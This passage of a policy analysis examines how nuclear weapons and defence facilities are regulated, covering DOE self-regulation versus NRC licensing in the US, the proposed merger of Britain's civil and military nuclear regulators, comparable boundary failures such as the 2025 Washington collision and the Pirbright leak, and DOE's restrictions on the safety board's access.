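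A perfect acceptance rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an advisory board has a reason to avoid recommendations it expects the Secretary to refuse, and a Secretary can accept a recommendation and then take years to act on it. DOE's abandoned plan for earthquake-proof ventilation at Los Alamos is one example of such delay.

By 2019, DOE was no longer accepting every recommendation the Board made. That year the Board issued Recommendation 2019-2 on the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where workers fill the gas reservoirs that go into warheads. The Board was concerned that a major fire or explosion there could release enough tritium to give people nearby very high radiation doses. DOE rejected the recommendation, saying that improvements already under way would deal with the problem. The Board reaffirmed its advice but could not order any changes. A licensor could have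 made DOE prove that the improvements were enough before work continued.

### The plan to bring in the NRC

Hazel O'Leary, who became Energy Secretary in 1993, wanted more than advice. She announced that year that DOE would seek outside regulation of worker safety. In 1994 four House members proposed a bill to have the NRC license all new DOE nuclear facilities, but it never got out of committee.

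O'Leary then appointed a 25-member committee in January 1995, chaired by Ahearne and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA. Its report that December recommended outside regulation of almost every aspect of safety at DOE sites. OSHA would regulate worker safety, except where its rules could interfere with preventing a nuclear accident, and the EPA would continue to regulate pollution. The committee could not decide whether the NRC or a strengthened DNFSB should regulate nuclear safety. It left the safety of nuclear explosives with DOE, so warhead assembly would have remained partly outside civilian regulation even under this plan, the most ambitious of the period.

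A working group of federal employees, mostly from DOE, compared two ways of doing this in December 1996:

- The NRC and the Board would share the work permanently, at a cost of $50–60 million a year. (Britain divides similar work between a civil and a military regulator.)
- The NRC would take over everything in stages over about ten years and absorb the Board's remaining staff, at a cost of $150–200 million a year.

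O'Leary chose the second option. The NRC had estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more employees to regulate the whole of DOE.

These figures covered only the regulators' costs. DOE's staff put the department's own costs at between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion in total, and most of the difference came from their assumptions about licensing. They reached the higher figure by assuming that every major facility would need its own licence and that nobody would find savings. The lower one assumed that a single licence could cover many facilities on a site and that productivity would rise by 40 per cent over ten years.

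By now the NRC was willing to take the work on. In March 1997 it endorsed a transfer of certain DOE facilities, as long as it received enough money and staff and a clear definition of its authority (NRC 1997). But O'Leary left office before DOE had sent Congress a bill, and her successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first.

### What the pilots found

The trials ran from October 1997 to January 1999. The NRC (1999) called them "simulated regulation", in which its staff compared a facility with the safety standards they thought appropriate but had no power to enforce them. The staff visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, and a basin at Savannah River that stored used fuel from reactors elsewhere.

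The facilities would have needed few changes to satisfy the NRC. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, Dicus (1999), then the NRC's chairman, told Congress that DOE's own requirements generally produced a comparable level of safety "when adhered to". She thought an outside regulator would help by making sure that DOE and its contractors followed them, and by removing the conflict of interest. The trials also raised practical problems. Regulating a whole site would be more efficient than regulating one building, because buildings share services such as radiation monitoring and emergency teams. And the NRC's rules on closing down a facility might not suit sites with decades of buried contamination.

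OSHA ran its own trials at Argonne in 1996, Oak Ridge in 1998 and Lawrence Berkeley in January 1999. Mande said that at each of the last two sites, inspectors visited 16 facilities, interviewed workers and wrote mock citations with proposed fines. They listed 75 alleged violations at Oak Ridge and 62 at Berkeley, many of them serious. OSHA inspections are normally unannounced, but DOE and OSHA had agreed in advance which areas to visit, so the sites may have looked better than usual.

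OSHA and DOE often disagreed about which hazards were serious. OSHA judged a hazard mainly by how badly it could injure somebody. DOE also considered how likely the injury was, and gave hazards that were unlikely to injure anyone a lower priority for repair. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it left some hazards that OSHA would have classed as serious unrepaired until DOE had the money. An outside regulator that set deadlines for repairs would have forced DOE to find the money sooner.

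GAO's main criticism of the three NRC trials, made in *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), was that they included no reactor, weapons plant or heavily contaminated facility, although these were the reason for considering outside regulation. Defence and clean-up sites made up 80 per cent of the DOE complex. DOE had picked the trial sites partly because their contractors were willing, and managers at Lawrence Berkeley had volunteered because they were confident of doing well.

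The trials were a poor guide to regulating a plutonium plant. The NRC estimated that overseeing Lawrence Berkeley would take a fifth of one employee's time each year, roughly what it spent on a large university with a research reactor, and nobody expected Los Alamos to take so little.

### Why DOE withdrew

In an August 1998 letter to the Board, the Department of Energy (1998) still expected "clear benefits" from outside regulation. By March 1999 the new Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, had written to Senator John Warner that the trials had not demonstrated those benefits. The department had originally planned trials at six or more sites, but it cancelled those that remained. Richardson thought outside regulation would probably cost more than it was worth.

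The regulators had interpreted the same trials differently. The transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999) records the commissioners' frustration. Edward McGaffigan said that the report on Lawrence Berkeley had been ready for most of a year but DOE would not agree to its release. Jeffrey Merrifield, who had followed the trials as a Senate aide, said he had heard only good things about them and was shocked that DOE had reversed its conclusions without new information. Carl Paperiello, who led the NRC's side, said that DOE's attitude had changed with its management.

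McGaffigan also thought DOE's cost estimates were so high because DOE had assumed it would keep all of its own inspectors and rules and add the NRC's. If the NRC licensed the contractor directly, he argued, it could treat the University of California at Berkeley like any other university with radioactive materials, and DOE could step back from oversight. He noted that Richardson had also promised in his letter to check compliance better and hold managers more accountable, which suggested that the existing system had gaps.

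GAO's *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1999) told Congress that each of the last three Secretaries had changed the department's position, and that Richardson's decision conflicted with the results of DOE's own trials. The decision may still have been right for the weapons plants, but DOE had chosen to leave them out of the trials, so it had no trial results to show whether it was.

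### The Board's case against licensing

The fullest argument against outside licensing came from the DNFSB in 1998. O'Leary's plan would have eliminated the Board, so it was arguing for its own survival. The NRC stood to gain staff and money from outside licensing, although Dicus said it was not seeking the work. GAO had nothing to gain from either outcome.

The Board had spent an average of less than $15 million a year since 1990, a tenth or less of the estimate for the NRC. But the Board only advised, and only on defence facilities, while the NRC would have written rules, issued licences and enforced them across all of DOE. Two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio, which had moved from DOE's rules to regulation by the NRC and OSHA, offer a more useful comparison. DOE's analysts calculated that regulation could account for up to 16 per cent of the plants' annual operating costs.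 From this, the Board predicted that outside regulation would add tens of millions of dollars a year to the cost of each of the most hazardous weapons facilities. GAO also drew on the experience with the NRC and OSHA, and concluded that outside regulation improved safety and accountability and was unlikely to be prohibitively expensive. Both could be right, since Congress might consider the safety improvements worth 16 per cent of a plant's operating costs.

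NRC licensing can involve formal hearings and appeals, which can cause delays. The Board cited a proposed enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose application failed after several years of hearings. It feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use the same process to cripple the weapons programme. The trials could not test this because nobody can challenge a simulated licence in court.

The size of the danger depends on how Congress writes the law. The Board acknowledged that ordinary citizens could not sue to enforce the NRC's rules or licence conditions at a commercial plant. The Ahearne committee wanted to let them do so at DOE sites, which would have given opponents of a weapons plant more legal means than opponents of a power station had. Congress could have brought in the NRC without allowing such suits, or with shorter hearings.

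The Board argued that if the NRC could refuse a licence for a weapons plant, it could overrule the President and Congress on national defence. In a 1997 lawsuit over the nuclear stockpile, government lawyers had told a court that even a short delay could weaken the country's deterrent. The national security argument is the Board's strongest, but the Board also mentioned a way around it, the presidential exemption in RCRA. A similar exemption could have kept the NRC from stopping essential work, while making the President take public responsibility for each exception.

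The Board wrote that DOE's injury record compared favourably with that of similar industries and that outside regulation would add little. In the trials, however, OSHA found that Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Lawrence Berkeley both had injury and illness rates above the national average. But neither is a weapons plant, and injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a rare nuclear accident, because a site with few falls and burns can still have a building that might not survive an earthquake.

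DiNunno (2002), a former Board member, argued in *Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* that DOE had fixed its old problems and needed time to improve under settled rules, which a change of regulator would disrupt. He admitted that DOE's history gave sceptics reason to ask how long the better behaviour would last. DOE rewrote its directives in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the sceptics were right to ask.

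### The science laboratories

Supporters kept pushing for outside regulation after 1999. The Board's chairman, Conway (2000), testified to Congress on a bill, never enacted, that would have extended such regulation to the defence facilities. Congress then took an easier step when it approved DOE's budget for 2002, telling the department to plan the move of its ten non-defence science laboratories to outside regulation.

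The case for self-regulation was weakest at the science laboratories. They made no warheads, so secrecy and urgency hardly applied, and the trials had covered similar sites. DiNunno called transferring them to an outside licensor "more symbolic than substantive", because it would remove only a small share of DOE's nuclear facilities from the department's own rules and save little money. He did not claim that a transfer would be dangerous.

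His objection also explains why the idea had little support. The laboratories that the NRC could most easily regulate were the ones that needed the least improvement. Congress never made the transfer. In December 2002 it instead ordered DOE to turn its worker safety requirements into a regulation with penalties. That regulation became Part 851, and DOE remained the regulator.

### Naval reactors

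The best evidence for self-regulation comes from the reactors that power the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. A joint Navy and DOE office runs them. The NRC does not license them, and Congress kept them outside the Board's authority.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the office in the late 1940s and led it for more than three decades. Since 1982 its director has served an eight-year term, far longer than most senior officials serve. The director is responsible for reactors from design to disposal, sets the safety standards, and controls crew training. The office's representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters. The office asks the NRC to review new reactor designs but does not need its approval.

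This arrangement makes one official responsible for both performance and safety, which is what critics of DOE objected to. Yet the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. When GAO reviewed the programme's sites on land in 1991, it found no significant deficiencies. In 1979, about half the core of a power reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Library of Congress, the NRC, the civil regulator, then tried to copy the detailed procedures and careful record-keeping of the Navy's self-regulated programme.

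Much of the evidence for the Navy's reactor safety record is secret or comes from the Navy itself. A safe reactor also doesn't guarantee a safe submarine. When the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy concluded that a seawater leak had probably caused electrical failures that shut down the reactor, leaving the crew without the power to surface. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at a reactor training site in South Carolina had been cheating on qualification tests for years. A sailor reported it, so the internal system worked, but slowly.

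DOE would find the Navy's record hard to copy, even if one accepts that record in full. The Navy runs a small number of similar reactors that its own office designed. In 1998 GAO counted 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 DOE sites, including research reactors, accelerators, fuel stores and plants for dismantling warheads. The naval office also has the engineers to challenge its contractors, whereas the Academy's committee found in 1987 that DOE depended on its contractors to identify problems.

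The Navy also has a stronger interest in safety than weapons plant managers do. A serious reactor accident could close foreign ports to its whole nuclear fleet, and the crew lives a few metres from the reactor. Managers at a weapons plant are certain to face trouble if they miss a delivery, while a badly protected glovebox may do no harm for decades.

Congress could give DOE's safety officials long terms and money for more engineers without creating an outside regulator. Those reforms would address the lack of expertise and the frequent changes of policy. But they would not give anyone outside the department the power to stop unsafe work, so they would suit a programme with one well-understood technology better than a collection of old and very different plants.

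## Dividing the work between civil and military regulators

Britain combines self-regulation with outside licensing in its nuclear weapons programme. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the civil regulator, licenses the factories where companies make warheads and build nuclear submarines. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), a team inside the Ministry of Defence, covers the naval bases, the submarines' reactors and the weapons themselves. The two overlap at several sites, and the government plans to merge them.

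### Where to draw the line

There are five common ways to share the work, and most countries mix them.

| Arrangement | How it works | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By site | Each regulator takes whole sites | Standards differ on either side of a fence, and nobody covers what crosses it |
| By hazard | One regulator takes radiation, another explosives, another pollution | The operator needs several approvals, and the demands can conflict |
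| By stage of work | One regulator covers construction or testing, another covers operation | The second regulator repeats the first one's checks, or trusts them too much |
| Lead regulator | All keep their powers, but one coordinates | The others defer to the lead, or the lead cannot settle a dispute |
| Merger | One body does everything | No other regulator is left to notice its mistakes |

Conflicting safety demands are a problem in nuclear work. A fire specialist may want sprinklers in a room that holds plutonium, while a specialist in accidental chain reactions wants to keep water out, because water slows neutrons and can help start a reaction. Both are right about their own hazard, so somebody has to weigh the two together.

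Handing work from one regulator to another can be expensive even when the work stays the same. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (Fingleton, 2025), describes asbestos removal from an old civil reactor at Winfrith in Dorset. After four years of progress, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of the approved work plan. The company that held the site licence had to get its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. The delay lasted 12 months and cost about £4 million, plus £4.5 million for postponing the next phase.

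The taskforce's example of successful coordination is Sellafield, a civil site in north-west England that stores and processes nuclear waste. Since 2014, senior people from six organisations have met every quarter to remove obstacles to the most urgent clean-up work. Fingleton treats this as evidence for having a lead regulator. But only two of the six, ONR and the Environment Agency, are regulators. The others are the site's operator, its owner and two government bodies. The group is better evidence that regulators and operators can cooperate when they agree on what is urgent. The taskforce acknowledges that the approach has worked only under that condition.

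### How the Atomic Weapons Establishment came under a civil licence

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes and dismantles Britain's warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. For decades, government staff ran it, and the licensing rules in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 did not bind the Crown.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 let ministers hand the work to a private company, and a contractor took over in 1993. The contractor at first kept the Crown's exemption from licensing, but ministers then ended it. In 1997 the civil nuclear inspectorate, which later became ONR, licensed both sites.

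A licence holder must make "adequate arrangements" to meet 36 standard conditions. ONR inspects the site and assesses its safety cases. It can direct the operator to shut down dangerous work, and it can prosecute. American weapons laboratories also have contractors, but no civil regulator has comparable powers over their work with plutonium.

In 2021 the Ministry of Defence took AWE back into public ownership. It became the owner of the company rather than making AWE part of the Crown again, so the sites stayed under licence. A government can therefore bring a weapons plant largely under civil law by changing the plant's legal form, without privatising it permanently.

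The licence covers the buildings and what happens in them, but not the design of the warhead. ONR can ask whether a building would contain the plutonium released by a fire. DNSR and the ministry's other specialists assess whether the weapon could go off by accident.

### What each regulator covers

DNSR issues authorisations, whose conditions largely copy those of an ONR licence. It adds conditions for problems that arise only in military work, and one for transport. But DNSR has no direct legal powers, because its authority comes from ministry policy. According to Fingleton, it can raise concerns, make recommendations and take a dispute to senior officials in the ministry, but it cannot enforce its decisions as ONR can.

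| Site or activity | ONR nuclear licence | DNSR's role |
|---|---|---|
| AWE at Aldermaston and Burghfield | Yes | Authorises work on the weapons programme |
| Rolls-Royce at Raynesway, Derby, which makes reactor cores | Yes | Oversees the design of the naval reactor |
| BAE Systems shipyard at Barrow, which builds the submarines | Yes | Covers the submarine's reactor, including its commissioning |
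| Babcock dockyard at Devonport, which refits them | Yes | Covers the submarine's reactor during maintenance |
| Naval base at Devonport, next to the dockyard | No | Authorises the site |
| Faslane and Coulport in Scotland, where submarines are based and warheads stored | No | Authorises the sites |
| Submarines at sea | No | Authorises operation of the reactor |

The licence column has gaps because the navy, which is part of the Crown, runs its own bases, and because the 1965 Act excludes any reactor that is part of a means of transport. Under that exclusion, a submarine's reactor would need no licence even if a company owned the submarine.

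Civil law still partly applies on naval bases, where ONR enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act within the limits of Crown immunity. Where the ministry exempts defence work from a particular law, its "at least as good" policy applies.

Civil regulators do not license the design of warheads or the operation of reactors at sea, and they have no enforcement powers over either. The main check on both is the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), whose staff work for the Ministry of Defence, as do the crews who run the reactors.

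The oddest case is Devonport, where a submarine can move a short distance from a licensed dock to an unlicensed berth with the same reactor on board, but inspectors have weaker powers at the berth than at the dock. ONR and DNSR have tried to keep their standards close so that this difference in powers matters less, but it would still matter a good deal if the navy and DNSR disagreed about whether the berth was safe.

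### The case for a merger

The taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in November 2025. It was asked to speed up civil and military nuclear projects without reducing safety. One of its main complaints was the number of regulators. Fingleton counted as many as six on a single defence project, while the UK government's summary of the report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), put the figure at eight.

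Companies on sites that both ONR and DNSR regulate have to comply with two nuclear regimes, often for the same piece of equipment. Some sites had informally agreed which regulator would take the lead, but most had not. The taskforce recommended merging DNSR into ONR, with a separate "defence enclave" for military work.

DNSR's lack of staff is at least as good a reason for a merger as duplication. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), in its interim report, called DNSR under-resourced. The final report added that DNSR's heavy reliance on contractors weakened its oversight. ONR employs more than 600 people, including specialists in earthquakes, reactor physics and digital control systems, whom a merged regulator could also use on military work.

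The taskforce also thought DNSR had been drawn into doing the ministry's own checking. Many organisations use "three lines of defence", in which the people doing the work control its risks, a second group oversees them, and internal auditors check both. DNSR had become the third line, although government guidance says a regulator should be outside all three. Rolls-Royce's engineers had already checked the technical details of naval reactors, and two more groups of reviewers were checking them again.

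These criticisms are plausible but hard to test. The taskforce kept the sources of its case studies anonymous so that they could speak freely, and it gave no figure for the cost of having two nuclear regulators when it argued for merging them. Its list of the merger's benefits also omits the most obvious one for safety, that DNSR's inspectors would no longer work for the ministry whose submarines they inspect.

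That benefit depends on what the merged body could do. Fingleton wanted DNSR to keep the ability to:

- regulate submarine reactors in service by authorisation, without interference from civil statutory regulation
- set its own policy where the Defence Secretary requires it
- apply exemptions from legislation for defence purposes
- keep information critical to the defence of allied nations away from civil regulators

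If Parliament accepts all of this, inspectors could change employer without gaining any power to order a submarine's reactor to shut down. ONR's engineers would improve the reviews, but the ministry would still make the final decision.

The taskforce also proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members, to settle disputes between regulators and make the final decision on large or novel questions. Some members, with security clearance, would handle defence cases in private, and the Defence Secretary might make the final decision in those cases. The operation of submarine reactors and nuclear weapons would stay outside the commission's authority.

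### The government's acceptance and the objections

UK ministers accepted the merger in *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026. They promised final plans and the first changes by autumn 2026, a working commission by summer 2028, and a completed merger by the end of 2028, with a "firewall" to protect national security. The 2028 dates conflict with the document's promise to implement everything by the end of 2027, although that promise was subject to the parliamentary timetable.

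They also promised to change ONR's legal purposes, which currently concern safety, security, transport and safeguards (measures that prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons). The summary of the government's plan says ONR will get a statutory objective "to further the delivery of our growth, climate and national security goals", but later passages say only that ONR will be able to consider such factors. It matters a great deal which version Parliament enacts, because a duty to further economic growth would give ONR a reason to approve a project it doubts, while permission to consider the economy would still let it put safety first whenever the two conflict.

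*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), an analysis by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises two objections that apply to the merger. Separate regulators with different legal duties examine each other's decisions to some extent, and merging them could reduce that scrutiny. A single regulator under clearer ministerial direction could also be, or appear to be, more open to political influence.

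The first objection is weaker when applied to ONR and DNSR than to ONR and the Environment Agency. DNSR and ONR ask similar questions using similar conditions, and DNSR cannot enforce its conclusions. The Environment Agency's job is to protect the environment, and it can refuse a permit.

The second objection is more serious for weapons work. Suppose ONR finds that a building at Aldermaston is unsafe and that closing it would delay warheads. Under the present law, ONR can concentrate on the danger, and a minister who thinks the warheads matter more has to find a legal way to give them priority. If ONR has its own national security objective, it may make that trade-off itself, in a technical decision that few people see. Congress separated the regulation of American nuclear power from its promotion in 1974 to remove this kind of conflict.

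Fingleton insisted that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions, and asked which department should sponsor it. ONR now answers to the Department for Work and Pensions because it was once part of the workplace safety regulator. Moving it to the energy or defence ministry would put it under a department that promotes nuclear technology. The taskforce could not find a clear solution and made no recommendation.

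Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex dispute the programme's premise. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the taskforce called regulators overly cautious without making its evidence easy to check. They also suspect that the cost of sustaining Britain's submarine industry is a hidden motive for the reforms. The motive is hard to prove, but their point about evidence is fair.

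In its corporate plan, ONR (2026) has already promised to be "less risk-averse" and to help the industry achieve the government's ambitions safely. Less caution about trivial risks could give inspectors more time for serious ones, but regulators tend to find out only afterwards which risks were trivial.

### Progress to December 2026

The lead regulator arrangement came first because it needed no new law. ONR became the default lead for nuclear fission and formed a group of six regulators that includes DNSR and the Environment Agency. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR told the Chancellor in September that the group would help resolve problems earlier in major programmes. Each regulator keeps its own powers, so ONR can organise a discussion with DNSR but cannot overrule it.

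The merger has moved more slowly. In May the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expected the bill to formalise the merger. But in July, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) found very little information about the bill's contents. The barristers thought the merger would require changes to the Energy Act 2013, which established ONR, and possibly to the 1965 licensing Act. The taskforce had also warned that treaty questions would need to be resolved.

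On 2 September 2026, ONR still described the merger as something the government had committed to do (*Reforming nuclear regulation*, Innovation News Network, 2026). Later that month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). Departments were missing even their revised deadlines.

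The Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, has since told the House of Commons that his ministry had begun carrying out the recommendations before the necessary legal changes, according to UA.News' *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*. He cited a new £8 billion contract as part of this work. Such a contract can speed up submarine building, but giving inspectors power over submarines requires legislation.

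### The collision over Washington

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civil agency, regulates American airspace, but military aircraft also fly in it. On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, put most of the blame on the FAA. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter at the permitted height could pass as little as 75 feet below a landing aircraft. It had not reviewed the route regularly or acted on warnings about the risk. It had data on more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near the airport.

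Controllers also relied too much on asking pilots to look out for other aircraft. The helicopter's crew flew above the route's 200-foot limit and did not keep clear of the airliner. Investigators criticised the Army for not warning its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be, and for lacking a complete system for finding such dangers.

Congress has been arguing about a military exemption from the rule that most aircraft near a large airport must broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. In 2019 the FAA let government aircraft switch the system off on sensitive missions, and the armed forces largely decided which missions qualified. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting. This was not the main cause of the crash, because controllers could see the helicopter on radar and had told its crew about the airliner. But the exemption was meant for secret operations, and a routine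 training flight had no obvious need for it.

In December 2025 Congress passed a defence bill that restricted training flights near Washington but let the armed forces waive the restriction with the Transportation Secretary's agreement. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the safety board, said it would make the airspace less safe. The Senate then passed the ROTOR Act, which would narrow the 2019 exemption and require more aircraft to receive the broadcasts as well as send them. The Pentagon withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026, and the bill won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. House committee leaders had proposed a different bill, the ALERT Act, and the two chambers had not agreed on a text by that spring.

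In this case the FAA, the civil regulator, had legal authority over the airspace and enough data to see the danger. It had let the Army, which wanted to avoid broadcasting, decide when to broadcast, and it did not check how the Army used that freedom. Removing the Army's exemption would solve only part of the problem, because the FAA had also failed to fix its own route.

### India's separation

India went in the opposite direction from Britain. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai does both civil research and weapons work. The civil regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, oversaw its safety until 2000. That year, two years after India tested nuclear weapons, the Department of Atomic Energy transferred oversight of the centre from the board to an internal safety council.

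The department removed the whole organisation from the board's oversight, so the board lost responsibility for civil research reactors and laboratories as well as weapons work. Dividing oversight by hazard or activity could have left the board with the facilities that held no secrets, but that arrangement would have been harder to run because the same staff and services support both civil and weapons work.

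The board already had little independence. The government had created it by executive order in 1983, and it reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the Department of Atomic Energy. A. Gopalakrishnan, a former chairman of the board, became a prominent critic of the arrangement. No statute had given the board its jurisdiction, so the department could remove the centre from it without asking Parliament.

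In December 2025 Parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1962. It opened nuclear power to private companies and established the board in statute, so a department can no longer abolish it by order. This helps most with power stations, where private investors and people living nearby need a credible regulator. Strengthening the board does not by itself restore its authority over the sites it lost in 2000, and the reasons for removing them, secrecy and control of the weapons programme, have not changed.

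### Pirbright

Civil departments can have the same conflicts of interest as military ones. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious viral disease of cattle and other livestock, broke out on farms in Surrey. The strain matched one in use a few miles away at Pirbright, where a publicly funded research institute and a private vaccine company, Merial, shared a site.

Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains that carried waste from the laboratories to a treatment plant. Construction vehicles from the site had then probably carried contaminated soil past the farms. The institute, the company and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had known for several years that the drains needed replacing, but had not agreed on funding.

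Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories' work with the virus and was also a major customer of the institute. It could have insisted on new drains, but as a customer it might then have had to help pay for them. The laboratories had separate licences but shared the pipe that was the weak point.

Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chairman of the Health and Safety Commission, reviewed the rules for the government later that year. He recommended a single set of rules for human and animal diseases, with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) as the regulator. HSE already had the right skills from inspecting laboratories that handled dangerous human diseases, so the government did not need to create a new regulator. HSE took over the inspection of animal disease laboratories in 2008.

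### Who looks after the boundary

In Washington and at Pirbright, the danger lay where two organisations' responsibilities met. The helicopter route ran under an approach path, and the drain connected two licensed laboratories. Several people knew about each problem, but none of them had both the duty and the means to fix it. Devonport has a similar boundary between the dock and the berth, although ONR and DNSR know about it and work on it together.

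Much also depends on who can change the division between civil and military regulators. The Department of Atomic Energy could take a research centre away from its regulator by order, and the American armed forces could largely decide when an exemption applied to their own flights. Civil regulation of AWE has been more secure since 1997 because the regulator's powers are in an Act of Parliament. The ministry can argue with ONR about a building at Aldermaston, but it cannot simply reassign the building to DNSR.

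A merger removes the boundary between two regulators but creates one inside the new body, between staff who are allowed to see military secrets and staff who are not. If ONR's defence enclave finds a fault in a type of pump that civil power stations also use, its staff will need permission to tell the civil inspectors.

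## Giving safety inspectors access to classified work

A security clearance allows inspectors to see classified information, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will show them what matters for safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has inspectors stationed at several weapons sites and a legal right of access, yet it has had two long disputes with the Department of Energy over what its staff may see. The first began in 2018 and seemed to end in 2022, and the second began in late 2025 and continues.

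### What an inspector needs

To see classified information, a person normally needs a clearance, which the government gives after a background check, and a "need-to-know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. The Energy Secretary grants these clearances, so DOE vets the people who inspect it.

An inspector needs several other kinds of access, and a programme can withhold any of them without formally refusing.

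| What the inspector needs | Why it matters | How a programme can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Without it the inspector cannot enter or read anything secret | Process the application slowly |
| Need-to-know | It determines which secrets a cleared inspector sees | Interpret the inspector's job narrowly |
| Presence on site | Work often differs from the written procedure | Classify the building as outside the inspector's authority |
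| Drafts | Advice is most useful before a decision | Wait until the document is final |
| Databases and schedules | They show which hazardous work is coming | Close the account or black out entries |
| Meetings | People voice doubts that never reach the slides | Stop sending invitations and offer a summary |
| Staff who may speak freely | Workers often notice problems first | Leave them unsure whether a manager must be present |

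Delay is the simplest way to restrict inspectors' access, and it often has little to do with secrecy. GAO's *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) compared two DOE offices at the Savannah River Site. The clean-up office let contractors answer the Board's document requests directly, while the NNSA office had five senior managers review each document first. NNSA's median response time grew by more, even though it received only about 550 requests between January 2017 and July 2020, compared with about 3,700 for the clean-up office. At Los Alamos, NNSA let its contractor answer, while the clean-up office sent every document through a single approver. If weapons secrets had caused the delays, NNSA would probably have been the slower office at both sites.

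### Order 140.1

The 1988 law that created the Board required the Energy Secretary to cooperate fully and give it "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary". The Secretary could deny a person access only if that person lacked a security clearance or did not need the access for their duties.

DOE's staff followed a manual that the department had first written with the Board's help in 1996. If the Board's staff asked for an unfinished document, the manager had to explain that it was a draft and hand it over if they still wanted it.

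By 2017 DOE had some reasonable complaints about the arrangement. According to the manual, the Board could accept or reject DOE's plans for carrying out its recommendations, a power that Congress had never given it. The directors of the national laboratories also complained that DOE was applying the Board's advice to sites with no defence work, so that an adviser had in effect become a regulator. DOE wrote a replacement on its own, showed the Board's chairman a draft on 26 April 2018 and issued it as Order 140.1 on 14 May. The order restricted access in several ways:

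- It did not apply to nuclear facilities in Hazard Category 3 or below, where DOE judged that an accident could do significant harm only in the immediate area.
- It defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which excluded workers.
- It let the Secretary withhold drafts, legally privileged papers and some personal records, and keep the Board out of meetings where officials were still working towards a decision.
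- It left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", so DOE would judge what the Board needed.

The first two restrictions depended on the same argument. DOE officials told GAO that a Category 3 facility could harm only people on the site, and that the Board had no authority over worker safety. One of DOE's lawyers had taken that view in 2012. But since 1990 DOE had accepted at least seven of the Board's recommendations on worker safety without objecting to its authority.

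By one estimate, DOE Order 140.1 would remove about 70 per cent of facilities from the Board's review, although DNFSB's formal list of objections, *Board Concerns with DOE Order 140.1*, gives no figure. Even if the estimate was right, the facilities most dangerous to the public stayed under review. Workers stood to lose more than the public, because the order excluded worker safety from the Board's review even at those facilities.

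DOE argued, correctly, that the order instructed only its own personnel and could not reduce the Board's legal powers, but the Board relies on those personnel for access to sites and documents. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the Board's staff testified at a hearing in August 2018 that they had had trouble getting information since May, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the plutonium facility there. DOE officials denied that their approach to safety had changed. The Board could still issue subpoenas, but its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, told Congress in 2019 that relying on them would slow its work.

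### The closed meetings at Pantex

The hardest disagreement to settle was over access to safety reviews at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads. In these reviews, experts assess whether a procedure could set off a nuclear explosive. They hear briefings, watch a demonstration and then discuss in private what might be wrong. The Board's staff had watched these discussions for years, but in 2018 NNSA stopped letting them in.

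NNSA's reason was that the experts had to be able to disagree openly. It said its own senior leaders stayed away from the discussions for the same reason. NNSA offered to brief the Board afterwards, but the Board replied that it could not analyse the process independently if it heard only somebody else's account. Both arguments are sound, because an outsider may make people more guarded and a summary can leave out an objection that the group dismissed too quickly. In April 2020 NNSA agreed to let the Board's staff return for a trial period as silent observers.

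### Congress's amendment and the 2022 agreement

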